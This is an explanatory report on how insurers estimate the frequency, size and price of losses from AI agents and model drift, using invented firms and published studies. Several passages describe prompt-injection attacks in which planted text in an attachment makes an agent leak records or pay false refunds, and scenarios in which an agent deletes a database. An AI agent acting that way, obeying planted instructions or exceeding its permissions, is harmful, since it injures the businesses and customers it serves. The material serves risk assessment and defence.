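Most insurers begin with a questionnaire. Panos Leledakis of the IFA Academy, a training firm, told Andrews that insurers were considering whether a company has rules for using AI, who can reach its data, and whether it trains its staff. He could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard test for cover. Trout and colleagues suggest more specific questions, such as whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out. They also suggest interviewing the person in charge of AI risk, who should be able to explain the agent's main safeguards.

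Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, either because they misunderstand the question or because they want a better price. Even correct answers describe the business only on the day it gives them. Underwriters may also be too trusting. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five claimed a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is at most weak evidence that underwriters overestimate their policyholders.

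A list of the agent's permissions is better evidence, because an engineer can check it. Permissions directly affect the share of successful attacks that reach a valuable action. If Larkfield's agent can look up only the order that a customer has named, planted text cannot make it fetch 20,000 records.

Other factors in the estimate come from technical tests. Besides red teaming, Trout and colleagues propose performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. They also propose chaos testing, in which engineers feed one agent's corrupted output to others and see whether the damage spreads. They recommend repeating tests regularly and rewarding applicants who give testers deeper access. Larkfield should expect a new test whenever it changes its model.

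Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure exposure by collecting data on AI use directly from foundation model providers and cloud companies, much as some car insurers collect driving data. The data could include the number of requests, the tools an agent calls, the model version, and how often the provider's filters block something. AIUC's partners typically see use jump when a company moves from a trial to full production. If Larkfield's conversations and hostile inputs both doubled, its expected claims would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, regardless of its revenue.

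Total volume can also mislead. An internal tool that summarises Larkfield's own contracts may process more text than the customer-service agent but no documents from outsiders. The number of outside messages and attachments would probably track the number of hostile inputs more closely. Providers already hold much of this data, but insurers would need agreements with them to get it, and Trout and colleagues expect frequent audits to come first.

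### The AIUC-1 audit

AIUC's technical standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls, and AIUC retests certified systems every quarter between annual audits. Cisco lists three AIUC-1 requirements that address direct prompt injection: third-party testing, detection of hostile inputs, and real-time filtering.

ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if spread evenly. If an agent passed all 417 and the tests were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate against similar attacks below about 0.7%.

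Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and STAR for AI. Only AIUC-1 sets a passing score for reliability tests; the others just require or recommend testing. A score is more useful for a frequency model than confirmation that a filter exists. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

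Lenny Zeltser points to several weaknesses in the AIUC-1 standard in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which system the audit covers. The company also picks its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

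AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses a similar argument for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on the assessments. The argument is only partly convincing for AIUC, because a managing general agent places most of the risk with an insurer. AIUC would lose business if its certificates proved unreliable, but perhaps only years after it had earned its fees. An insurer that relies on AIUC-1 should at least check that the certificate covers the agent, tools and model version it is about to insure.

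### Who buys the cover

Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. For example, a market might have equal numbers of careful and careless shops. A careful shop averages 0.02 claims a year and a careless one 0.18. If the insurer pays $50,000 per claim, its expected annual payout is $1,000 for a careful shop and $9,000 for a careless one.

An insurer that cannot tell the shops apart has to charge at least the average expected loss, $5,000. Many careful shops will refuse to pay five times their own expected loss. If only the careless ones stay, the insurer loses an average of $4,000 a year on each policy. Raising the price to $9,000 would stop the loss but leave the careful shops without affordable cover.

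The Geneva Association's survey suggests that adverse selection is a danger for AI cover. Xu and colleagues modelled this problem with 25,000 simulated uses of AI agents. When every customer of a product paid the same price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per use, and financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Basing prices on the agent's logged actions and the customer's assets cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Part of that improvement was built in, because the simulation used similar rules to set the prices and to generate the losses used to check them.

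Audits can also help careful firms show insurers that they are careful. In Fortune, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared certification to airbags, which earn a driver better insurance terms. If Larkfield has good controls, an audit may pay for itself through a lower premium. A careless competitor has less reason to order one. This works only if the audit is hard to pass with bad controls, so letting the vendor choose what the audit covers is a serious weakness.

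### Do tests and controls predict claims?

In the frequency model, the success rate depends only on Larkfield's system, but attackers also change their methods and targets. If Larkfield limits its daily refunds, they may go after customer records instead. A fixed test becomes less informative once developers have trained their models to pass it and attackers have switched to other methods. The nuclear insurers did not have this problem, because reactors do not adapt to get around inspections.

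Records of what an agent does may also be weak predictors. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, Xu and colleagues' risk score distinguished failures from successes with an ROC-AUC of 0.637, where guessing would score 0.5. A neural network trained on the same logs reached only 0.676. These were failures at coding tasks rather than insurance claims.

Cyber insurers have demanded controls for years, so their results offer more evidence. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims, here including legal defence. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups in 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr, according to NAIC data. Trout and colleagues find that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst 25% of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a wave of ransomware. They conclude that careful selection, required controls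 and advice to customers reduced claims.

Other explanations could account for much of the gap. An insurer can lower its loss ratio by charging more, without preventing any attacks. The reverse may be happening now. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the US cyber loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, while prices were falling. If claims stay the same and premiums drop by 10%, a loss ratio of 48% becomes 53%. Luck matters too, because sorting insurers by each year's results will put some in the best quarter of insurers and others in the worst, even if all of them are equally skilled.

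Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years for insured firms and by 250% across the economy. The survey is better evidence than the loss ratios because it does not depend on premiums. But firms that buy insurance may already have been more careful, or may have improved their security for other reasons.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars, including Wolff, generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm by improving security. One reason is that insurance can attract criminals, who expect an insured company to pay a ransom more readily. This should matter less for Larkfield's false refunds, because the thief takes the money directly. It could matter a great deal if an attacker used the agent to lock the order database and demand a ransom.

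An insurer could test AI controls more directly by paying for red teaming and repairs at a randomly chosen half of its customers, then comparing claims. Random selection would keep careful firms from ending up mostly in one group. If the controls halved the frequency from 0.1 claims per policy per year to 0.05, the insurer would need about 470 policy-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they halved it from 0.01 to 0.005, the insurer would need about 4,700, and the customers' models would probably change several times before the trial ended.

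## How do underwriters estimate the size of a loss and set a premium?

A frequency of 0.1 claims a year could justify a premium of $500 or $500,000, depending on how large the claims are. Underwriters know more about size than frequency, because a leaked customer record costs about the same to deal with whether an AI agent leaked it or an employee lost a laptop. But the largest losses are rare and can account for most of the expected cost.

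Underwriters have few AI claims to average, so they estimate the size of a loss from the cost of similar losses that did not involve AI, from red teaming, and from written scenarios.

### Similar losses without AI

Trout and colleagues argue that much existing cost data also applies to AI losses. A company whose chatbot reproduces copyrighted text faces much the same legal risk as one whose employee does, and they think the same holds for data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes using claims from cyber, media liability, technology E&O and product liability insurance, as well as the first AI lawsuits.

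The estimated size of a loss depends heavily on the comparison used. IBM's 2024 report put the average cost of a data breach at $4.88 million, which Xu and colleagues use as a reference point. Larkfield's leak of 20,000 records cost $265,000, about an eighteenth of that. Scaling by the number of records can mislead too. Larkfield paid $13.25 a record, so a leak of 2,000 records might seem to cost $26,500. But $105,000 of Larkfield's bill went to investigators and lawyers, who would charge nearly as much for the smaller leak. If their fees stayed the same and the other costs fell in proportion, the smaller leak would cost $121,000.

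The size of a payment fraud loss depends more on how much the victim is allowed to pay out than on the technology used. Arup lost £20 million to a deepfake because the deceived employee could send very large transfers. Larkfield's agent can pay out only $500 at a time, so old frauds against clerks with low spending limits are probably a better guide to Larkfield's losses than the Arup case.

Claims for professional error can hide the scale of an AI failure. A doctor who misreads scans harms only that doctor's patients, while a faulty diagnostic system repeats its error wherever a hospital has installed it. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, built this into an early model of AI liability:

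total loss = number of users × (loss from errors + allowance for unpredictable behaviour).

The reported average time for a diagnosis from a CT scan is 0.744 minutes with AI assistance and 3.623 minutes for a doctor. At those speeds, ten machines would get through about 49 times as many patients as one doctor. An underwriter can learn from malpractice claims what one wrong diagnosis costs, but not how many wrong diagnoses to expect from one fault.

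Claims files can also understate the largest losses. If a policy has a $1 million limit, the insurer may record a $20 million loss as a $1 million payment, so severity estimates based on those payments will be too low.

### The worst action a tester can reach

Red teaming can show how much damage a particular system could do. Suppose testers find that Larkfield's agent will look up any customer who is named in an attachment, with no limit on the number of look-ups, and that the database holds 600,000 customers. In the earlier leak, the costs that grow with the number of records came to $8 a record. The worst reachable leak would therefore cost about

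$105,000 + 600,000 × $8 ≈ $4.9 million,

or 18 times as much as the leak of 20,000 records. The testers supply the number of records, and ordinary breach claims supply the cost of each. Armilla and AIUC already price partly from technical checks of each customer's system, and both sell insurance that depends on such checks being informative.

Trout and colleagues compare red teaming to crash testing cars. They argue that a system which never leaks sensitive data or makes unauthorised payments under sustained attack has a much lower risk of extreme losses. This is true only if real attackers are no better than the testers. A month after the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code, another researcher succeeded against the same model.

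A fixed permission gives a firmer bound. If the database itself limits each session to 50 look-ups, no wording in a PDF can raise that limit, although an attacker could still open more sessions. Red teaming can also make the estimate too high, because the worst action a paid tester finds may be of no use to a criminal. It's best to treat the $4.9 million as a possible loss and estimate its probability separately.

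### Written scenarios

A scenario describes a loss as a sequence of events and assigns a cost to each. Zhu recommends that insurers keep a library of scenarios for pricing, reinsurance and capital planning. The library would cover planted instructions, fraud by agents, large-scale drift, suppliers' outages and physical damage.

Suppose Larkfield's agent deletes the order database. The last backup is two days old and restoring it takes three days. Larkfield loses $75,000 of profit ($25,000 a day), spends $20,000 re-entering orders and pays $15,000 to customers whose furniture never arrives, for a total of $110,000. If the agent can also delete the backups and rebuilding takes three weeks, the lost profit alone is $525,000. Comparing the two cases is useful mainly because it shows what the underwriter should check, which here is whether the agent can reach the backups.

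A scenario gives the size of a loss but not its probability, and a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. People also tend to write about disasters they have already heard of. Xu and colleagues collected 31 public losses to check the range of their own estimates. The losses range from $812, for wrong fare information from Air Canada's chatbot, to $2.3 billion, a company projection for the 2024 cyberattack on the US payments firm Change Healthcare. Most of the 31 did not involve an AI agent, and Xu and colleagues do not use them to estimate how often losses happen.

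### From loss sizes to a premium

Tarn is an imaginary payroll company, much larger than Larkfield, and its figures are invented too. Its agent answers employers' questions and can change the bank details on an employee's record. In 90% of losses, a few salaries are diverted, at a cost of $100,000 including the clean-up. In 9%, one employer's whole payroll is diverted, at a cost of $1 million. In the remaining 1%, bank and salary records leak and lead to lawsuits, at a cost of $20 million. Tarn's policy has a retention of $50,000 and a limit of $5 million per loss.

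| Size of loss | Chance, given a loss | Share of mean loss | Insurer pays | Share of mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| $1 million | 9% | $90,000 | $950,000 | $85,500 |
| $20 million | 1% | $200,000 | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Total | 100% | $380,000 | | $180,500 |

More than half of the mean loss comes from the rarest case, a $20 million loss. Because of the limit, Tarn would bear $15 million of that loss, so the insurer's largest expected cost comes from the $1 million case.

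Suppose the frequency estimate is 0.1 claims a year. The insurer then expects to pay 0.1 × $180,500 = $18,050 a year. If it aims to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, it charges

$18,050 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $30,100.

The other $12,000 or so has to cover staff, brokers, reinsurance and profit. A 60% target is a little above the 53% that US cyber insurers spent on claims in 2025.

The 1% chance of a $20 million loss is a guess, and the price depends on it. The next table shows a range of values for that chance, with the difference from the $100,000 case and the premium for a $20 million limit at each value.

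| Chance of the $20 million case | Mean loss | Premium, $5 million limit | Premium, $20 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $280,500 | $26,000 | $38,400 |
| 1% | $380,000 | $30,100 | $55,000 |
| 2% | $579,000 | $38,300 | $88,200 |
| 5% | $1,176,000 | $63,100 | $187,700 |

Doubling the chance from 1% to 2% raises the premium by 27% with the lower limit and by 60% with the higher one. An insurer that is unsure about rare, very large losses therefore has a good reason to offer low limits, even if customers want higher ones.

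An insurer would be very slow to correct a wrong guess from its claims experience. At 0.1 claims a year per policy, it needs about 1,000 policy-years to see 100 claims. If the true chance that a claim is a $20 million loss is 1%, there is a 37% probability that none of the 100 is. At 2%, the probability is still 13%.

Losses can take any size, so actuaries usually fit a curve instead of choosing three cases. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are likely enough to affect the average substantially. A common curve for such losses is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Xu and colleagues assume a lognormal curve for financial tasks, with a median loss of about $163,000 and a mean of $501,000. The largest 1% of losses account for about a fifth of the total cost. Raising the curve's spread parameter from 1.5 to 2 increases the mean to $1.2 million without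 changing the median.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the cost of AI usage rather than AI failures, considers both the lognormal and the gamma, which makes the mathematics easier. For financial tasks, the estimated chance that a loss exceeds $50 million is about one in 15,000 with the lognormal, but about one in ten million with a gamma curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. An underwriter who has only a mean and standard deviation from someone else's report can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

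### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it up or down.

| Term | What it measures | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of an incident | Similar losses and red teaming, with judgement about the largest losses |
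| Probability | Chance of an incident per unit of use | Tests of the system until claims data exists, with judgement about how tests relate to real use |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Measurement, if the provider shares usage records |
| System | The agent's design and safeguards | Mostly judgement |
| Sector | Harm that the same mistake does in different industries | Judgement, helped by claims in other kinds of insurance |
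| Accumulation | Losses on many policies from one cause | Almost entirely judgement |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium that the insurer keeps | The insurer's choice |

Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic and give no values for the adjustments. They acknowledge that the effect of a system's features may be hard to quantify and that accumulation is the most uncertain term, although they think insurers can keep it low for now through exclusions. Because the formula multiplies the system, sector and accumulation terms, setting each one 25% too high makes the premium 1.25³ ≈ 1.95 times what it should be.

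The formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs. With all three adjustments set to 1, it reproduces Tarn's $30,100 only if the "profit margin" is 40% and includes those costs. A 10% margin would give about $20,100, which leaves only $2,000 after expected claims.

The severity term also has to allow for the retention and limit, because defences can affect the insurer and the customer very differently, which a single multiplier for "system" cannot capture. If Tarn halved its $100,000 losses, each would equal the retention, and the insurer would pay nothing on nine losses in ten. Halving the $20 million loss would save Tarn $10 million and the insurer nothing, because the insurer would still pay its full $5 million limit.

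Trout and colleagues want insurers to give larger discounts for defences that work better. They contrast CaMeL, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted data by design, with filters that a creative attacker can get past. They don't propose a discount rate for either, but they cite examples from older markets. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers have given discounts of up to 25%.

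A 25% discount would save Tarn about $7,500 on its premium. A 40% discount would cut the premium to $18,050, which equals the expected claims and leaves nothing for expenses, so the insurer can afford such a discount only if the defence reduces claims by about as much. Trout and colleagues accept that the strongest controls may be excessive in low-risk sectors. Tarn has more reason to pay for them because it moves other people's salaries and bears an expected $19,950 a year in losses that the policy does not cover.

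An underwriter could easily count the same defence twice. If testers attacked Tarn's agent with CaMeL in place, the measured failure rate already reflects CaMeL's benefit, and an underwriter who gives a further discount for it is assuming an extra benefit that nobody has measured.

### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues would price each task separately, using the record of the agent's actions (its trace), the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. The scoring follows fixed rules, so a customer or a claims handler can check how the price was calculated.

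Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, changing a database, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on five features: how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens in the task, and how clearly the records would show that the agent caused any harm. The total is the irreversibility score multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that only reads a file scores zero.

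In their worked example, an agent has to fix the way a program handles dates and then run an update on a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. Editing the program scores 0.081. The update overwrites live records without a trial run and scores

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.62.

The score for the whole task is a weighted sum of the average action score and the worst action score, 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 ≈ 0.29. A standard S-shaped curve converts that into a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

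In general, the method then allows for the policy's terms:

expected claim = chance of loss × strength of the evidence × (1 − customer's share) × mean payment after retention and limit.

The premium adds a charge for extreme losses, which uses the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, a measure called CVaR. In the example that average is about $18,327, and the premium is

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324.

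That is a lot to pay to insure one task. The same paper assumes that a human review of a risky action costs a software company $80, so Larkfield or Tarn would do much better to stop the update and review it. The result also depends on small choices. The "worst" part of the score is the average of the riskiest fifth of actions, which would ordinarily mean two of the ten, but the example uses only one. Using two would cut the chance of loss to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

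In Xu and colleagues' simulated portfolio, this is the method that cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. These are the severities and failure rates behind a related set of results:

| Type of task | Assumed mean loss | Assumed chance of failure | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | $501,000 | 15% | $75,200 |
| Coding | $24,300 | 12% | $2,900 |
| Web and customer support | $13,400 | 10% | $1,300 |
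| Documents | $4,100 | 7% | $300 |

The four expected losses average $19,900. The overcharges and undercharges that Xu and colleagues found under a flat price match the gaps between that average and each agent type's expected loss, so an insurer could remove most of them by asking what the agent is for. The simulation generated each trace from the same hidden chance of failure that the price was supposed to estimate, so the $569 figure does not show that real traces reveal as much.

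In one of three further checks, Xu and colleagues had an expert review the labels on 300 real traces. The reviewer left 295 unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement easier. The reviewer also judged the reasoning behind the loss fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest.

Xu and colleagues checked that their method had not left out a common type of loss by comparing its categories with 10,037 incidents from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. All but one incident fitted at least one category, but 93.1% fitted a single broad one, the exposure of private data or secrets, so this is weaker support than it seems. They did not use the database to estimate how often losses occur or how large they are.

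The last check used 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, with assumed dollar values attached. Using the method to choose which actions to review or isolate cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, from roughly $11,000 to $3,069, with interventions in 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule, which stopped every deletion, database change and financial action, intervened in 25.7% of tasks and reduced that average to $5,018.

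None of the 72% reduction came from better pricing, since a premium pays for a loss without preventing it. The reduction also depends on an assumption about how much of a loss a review prevents. In Anthropic's test of human approval, only 13.6% of people refused a clearly dangerous command. If Tarn's reviewers were that inattentive, its worst losses would fall by much less than 72%.

Xu and colleagues set the severities used in all of these results from public cases and scenarios, without insurers' closed claims. The results test whether the method ranks and separates risks sensibly, and the dollar figures are not market rates. The paper also suggests excluding prompt injection from the policy unless the customer followed specified controls and the contract accepts the remaining risk. Its prices therefore mainly cover an agent's own mistakes, and an underwriter who wanted to cover attacks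 would need to add a separate estimate for them.

### Paying for the bad years

An insurer with 100 policies like Tarn's would collect about $3 million a year and expect to pay $1.8 million in claims. About once in ten years it would have to pay a $5 million claim, which is more than a year and a half of premiums. It would need capital or reinsurance to survive that year, and both cost money.

Insurers and models differ on how much to charge for this. Tarn's insurer would pay an average of $311,000 in the worst 5% of years. The formula that priced the database update would turn that into a premium of about $112,000, nearly four times the $30,100 from the 60% target. That seems too high for an insurer with many independent policies, because their bad years rarely coincide and each policy needs less capital behind it. It may be reasonable if one failure can hit many policies at once. *Insurance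 as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, builds its premium from expected loss, a stress loss and expenses, with a further factor of 2.56 for extreme losses. That factor comes from settings chosen for the simulation, not from claims.

Charging more for extreme losses makes an insurer more likely to stay solvent but drives customers away. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with a conditional value at risk (CVaR) charge of 0.3 for extreme losses covered a year's claims and expenses in 23.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% under a rival formula. Only 14.8% of customers bought at that price. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased the share of solvent runs to 79.8%. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance, so the results overstate how often a real insurer would fail.

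The rival formula resembles one from Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, who designed a system for insuring payments that AI agents make. The agent's owner pledges collateral, and the insurer covers the rest:

premium = chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading).

In one example, a user gives an agent $10 to exchange for Canadian dollars, the owner pledges $1 and the insurer charges $0.20. Severity is easy to estimate because the loss can't exceed $10. It is harder to estimate for a leak of Tarn's salary records, where the loss has no such limit.

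Xu and colleagues criticise this kind of formula for underpricing. It would set a premium of about $3,732 for the database update, well below the expected loss of $6,453. But the premium is lower partly because the collateral would cover some of the loss, so the comparison is fair only if nobody has pledged collateral.

Hua and colleagues tested their formula on 5,000 simulated jobs with an underwriter who knew every job's true chance of failure. The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no loading and $3,419 ahead with a 10% loading. They conclude that an insurer needs a loading to survive. That is right, but this one run is weak evidence for it, because a premium equal to the expected payment breaks even on average and a small loss could easily be bad luck. The loading also put customers off, reducing the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% with no loading to 12.6% with a 100% loading.

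They also simulated an underwriter that recognised none of the risk. It charged nothing, cover was taken out for 82% of jobs, and it ended $67,483 in debt. Fast sales of a new AI policy may therefore mean the premium is too low.

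## How is insurance against model drift priced?

When someone tricks Larkfield's agent into paying false refunds, the insurer can list the payments that made up the loss. Losses from drift are harder to identify because the model made mistakes even when it was new, its accuracy falls gradually, and its owner expects some decline. If the contract only promised to pay for "losses from drift", the insurer couldn't tell which mistakes it owed money for. The contract therefore has to state how accurate the model must be, who checks this and how, and how long the coverage lasts.

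### How aiSure works

Munich Re's aiSure does this by backing a performance guarantee. Suppose Larkfield replaces its fraud filter with one from Penhale, an imaginary software vendor. Penhale guarantees that the filter will catch at least 95% of attempted frauds and promises to pay for the losses if it doesn't. Penhale then insures that promise with Munich Re.

According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer first reviews how the vendor builds, monitors and updates the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate the likelihood of a shortfall. In *Insuring AI*, a talk for actuaries, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel (2023) adds that the company looks at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of cases. Premiums are lower for models that perform better and more consistently.

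If the filter falls short, Larkfield reports the missed frauds to Penhale with proof. Penhale pays Larkfield and claims the money back from Munich Re. Peter Bärnreuther, another Munich Re underwriter, described this process to Deighan and Diesinger for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (2025). A second version of aiSure covers companies against shortfalls in models they use themselves, and would have suited the $300,000 loss from the filter Larkfield built itself.

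The first policy, in 2018, covered an anti-fraud model. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure found few buyers at first and that Munich Re formed a dedicated AI team only in 2021. Munich Re's *aiSure* page now lists twelve customers and partners. Another customer, TWAICE, estimates the health of electric-car batteries from a simulated "digital twin" (Carrier Management, 2022).

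| Vendor | What its AI does | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| TWAICE | Estimates battery health | Eight times the fee for that battery if the estimate is off by more than 2% |
| Barkr | Values luxury goods that secure loans | The difference, if a valuation is wrong |
| MKIII | Assesses borrowers for credit unions | Losses from prediction errors, drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour |
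| LiveEO | Detects deforestation from satellite images | Eligible losses from wrong classifications |

In 2026 Munich Re also began working with Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer whose cyber underwriters sell the cover with an initial limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Possible thresholds include catching 98% of fraudulent transactions or valuing a property within 10% of its final sale price, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

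Most public descriptions of aiSure come from Munich Re and its partners, who have a product to sell, and they contain little about claims. Bärnreuther disclosed one case, in which Munich Re had insured a model that treated short-notice hotel bookings as a sign of card fraud. During the Covid lockdowns many honest customers made such bookings, so the model wrongly flagged more legitimate bookings and missed more fraud, and the vendor's team couldn't retrain it fast enough. Munich Re had several small losses, but Bärnreuther gave no amounts. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that the product had claims experience, but he gave no figures either.

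Armilla sells an AI product warranty alongside its liability policy. Leung and colleagues describe the warranty as a way for vendors to stand out when selling to large companies, and Munich Re markets aiSure to vendors in the same way. A customer comparing such guarantees should check both the accuracy they promise and what they pay. A refund of a $20,000 licence fee would be worth far less to Larkfield than payment for $300,000 of missed frauds.

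### How little of the price is for bad luck

Suppose Penhale's filter catches 97% of frauds. Criminals still attempt 2,000 a month against Larkfield, averaging $500 each, and the filter misses about 60 of them. The guarantee pays for every missed fraud beyond the first 100 (5% of attempts) in a month.

Even if the filter never changes, the monthly count will vary by chance. The standard error, a measure of this variation, is

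√(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points.

The threshold is two points below the true rate, which is more than five standard errors, so an unchanged filter would fall below it in fewer than one month in a million. Even then it would miss the threshold by only two or three frauds, so the expected payout from bad luck is less than one cent a year.

Penhale doesn't know the true rate. If its 97% comes from a single test on 2,000 frauds, the filter may have been somewhat worse than that from the start. Allowing for this raises the expected payout to perhaps $20 a year, which is still negligible. Almost all of the price covers the chance that the filter, or the fraud it faces, will change.

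If the contract instead checked a sample of only 200 frauds a month, an unchanged filter would score below 95% in about 4% of months, and at least once in 39% of years. Much of the premium would then pay for false alarms, and Penhale and its insurer would argue over apparent shortfalls caused by sampling error.

### Estimating the change

An insurer can get some idea of gradual change from past data. Penhale could train a copy of its filter on data up to each of ten past dates and test each copy on frauds from a year later. Suppose the catch rate fell by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If yearly changes roughly follow a bell curve, and the insurer allows for the small sample of ten, the chance of ending the year below the guaranteed level is as follows.

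| Guaranteed catch rate | Chance of a shortfall after a year |
|---|---|
| 97% | 70% |
| 96% | 30% |
| 95% | 7% |
| 94% | 1% |

Raising the guaranteed performance level by one percentage point multiplies the risk of a claim several times, so a vendor that wants an impressive figure for its marketing will pay a much higher premium.

An insurer can learn little about a lockdown or a new type of fraud from ten ordinary years, so it also needs stress tests. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) suggests a useful way to design them. The tester looks for the smallest change that would push performance past an agreed limit, rather than choosing a disaster and measuring the damage. Suppose Penhale's filter catches only half of the frauds that criminals send to addresses near the cardholder's home. The overall catch rate would drop to 95% if 4.3% of frauds took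 that form, and to about 85% if a quarter did.

The stress test shows how bad a sudden change could be. Its probability is a judgement, set here at 3% a year.

| What happens during the year | Chance | Insurer pays | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stays above 95% | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Gradual decay: it catches 93% for four months | 7% | $80,000 | $5,600 |
| Sudden change: it catches 85% for three months | 3% | $300,000 | $9,000 |
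| Total | 100% | | $14,600 |

If the insurer spends 60% of premiums on claims, as in the Tarn example, it charges about $24,300. But ten years without a sudden change are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of up to 26%, which would raise the premium to about $139,000. Good data on gradual decay therefore isn't enough to set the price, because most of the expected cost comes from sudden changes, which the data doesn't contain.

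Munich Re's published research has the same gap. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023), by Singh, Sarna and colleagues at Munich Re and Oxford, covers models that predict a quantity, such as a battery's health. It gives a method for estimating the chance that an error will exceed a set limit. In its simplest form, the method is close to counting. If 20 out of 1,000 test predictions missed by more than the limit, the estimated chance is about 2%. Singh and colleagues prove that their estimate is on average no lower than the true failure rate, so an insurer that used it shouldn't undercharge.

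That proof holds even if the inputs change, as long as the insurer knows how they have changed and gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. In simulations with a strong change, estimates without these weights understated the model's risk. The proof also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. The lockdowns broke that assumption, because a short-notice hotel booking stopped being a sign of fraud. Singh and colleagues leave abrupt changes in markets and customer behaviour to future work.

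Monitoring can't fully make up for this. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a monitor on cases where the inputs look the same but the right answers change. After 2,000 checks, the monitor had caught a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time. An insurer that expects to detect drift early and cancel or reprice the policy will often be too late.

### How long should the policy last?

Bärnreuther said that all of Munich Re's AI policies run for one year. A shorter policy lets the insurer re-examine the model sooner, but every examination costs money. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, work out the best compromise for a model that decays steadily. If renewal costs C and the monthly cost of decay grows by s every month, the best interval is

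T = √(2C ÷ s).

Suppose it costs $45,000 to re-examine and retrain Penhale's filter, and decay raises the monthly cost by $2,500 each month. The best interval between retrainings is √(90,000 ÷ 2,500) = 6 months, at an average cost of $15,000 a month. Waiting a year would raise the average to $18,750.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply a more detailed version to AI that reads mammograms. For screening, the best interval was 25.4 months if the model's ability to tell cases apart decayed by 10% a year, and 11.5 months if it decayed by 60%. Both figures depend on an assumed renewal cost. The calculation also leaves out sudden changes during the policy, such as a lockdown, so it is more useful for scheduling maintenance than for dealing with such changes.

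### Disputes a guarantee can cause

Larkfield knows which cardholders disputed a payment, and Penhale knows what its filter decided, but neither is a neutral judge of the filter's catch rate. Suppose that in one month 40 cardholders forget what they bought and wrongly report fraud. If Larkfield counts these reports as missed frauds, the measured catch rate falls from 97% to about 95%. Penhale has a strong reason to object if it bears the cost, but less reason if an insurer does. The contract should define fraud and let the insurer inspect a random sample of the disputed cases.

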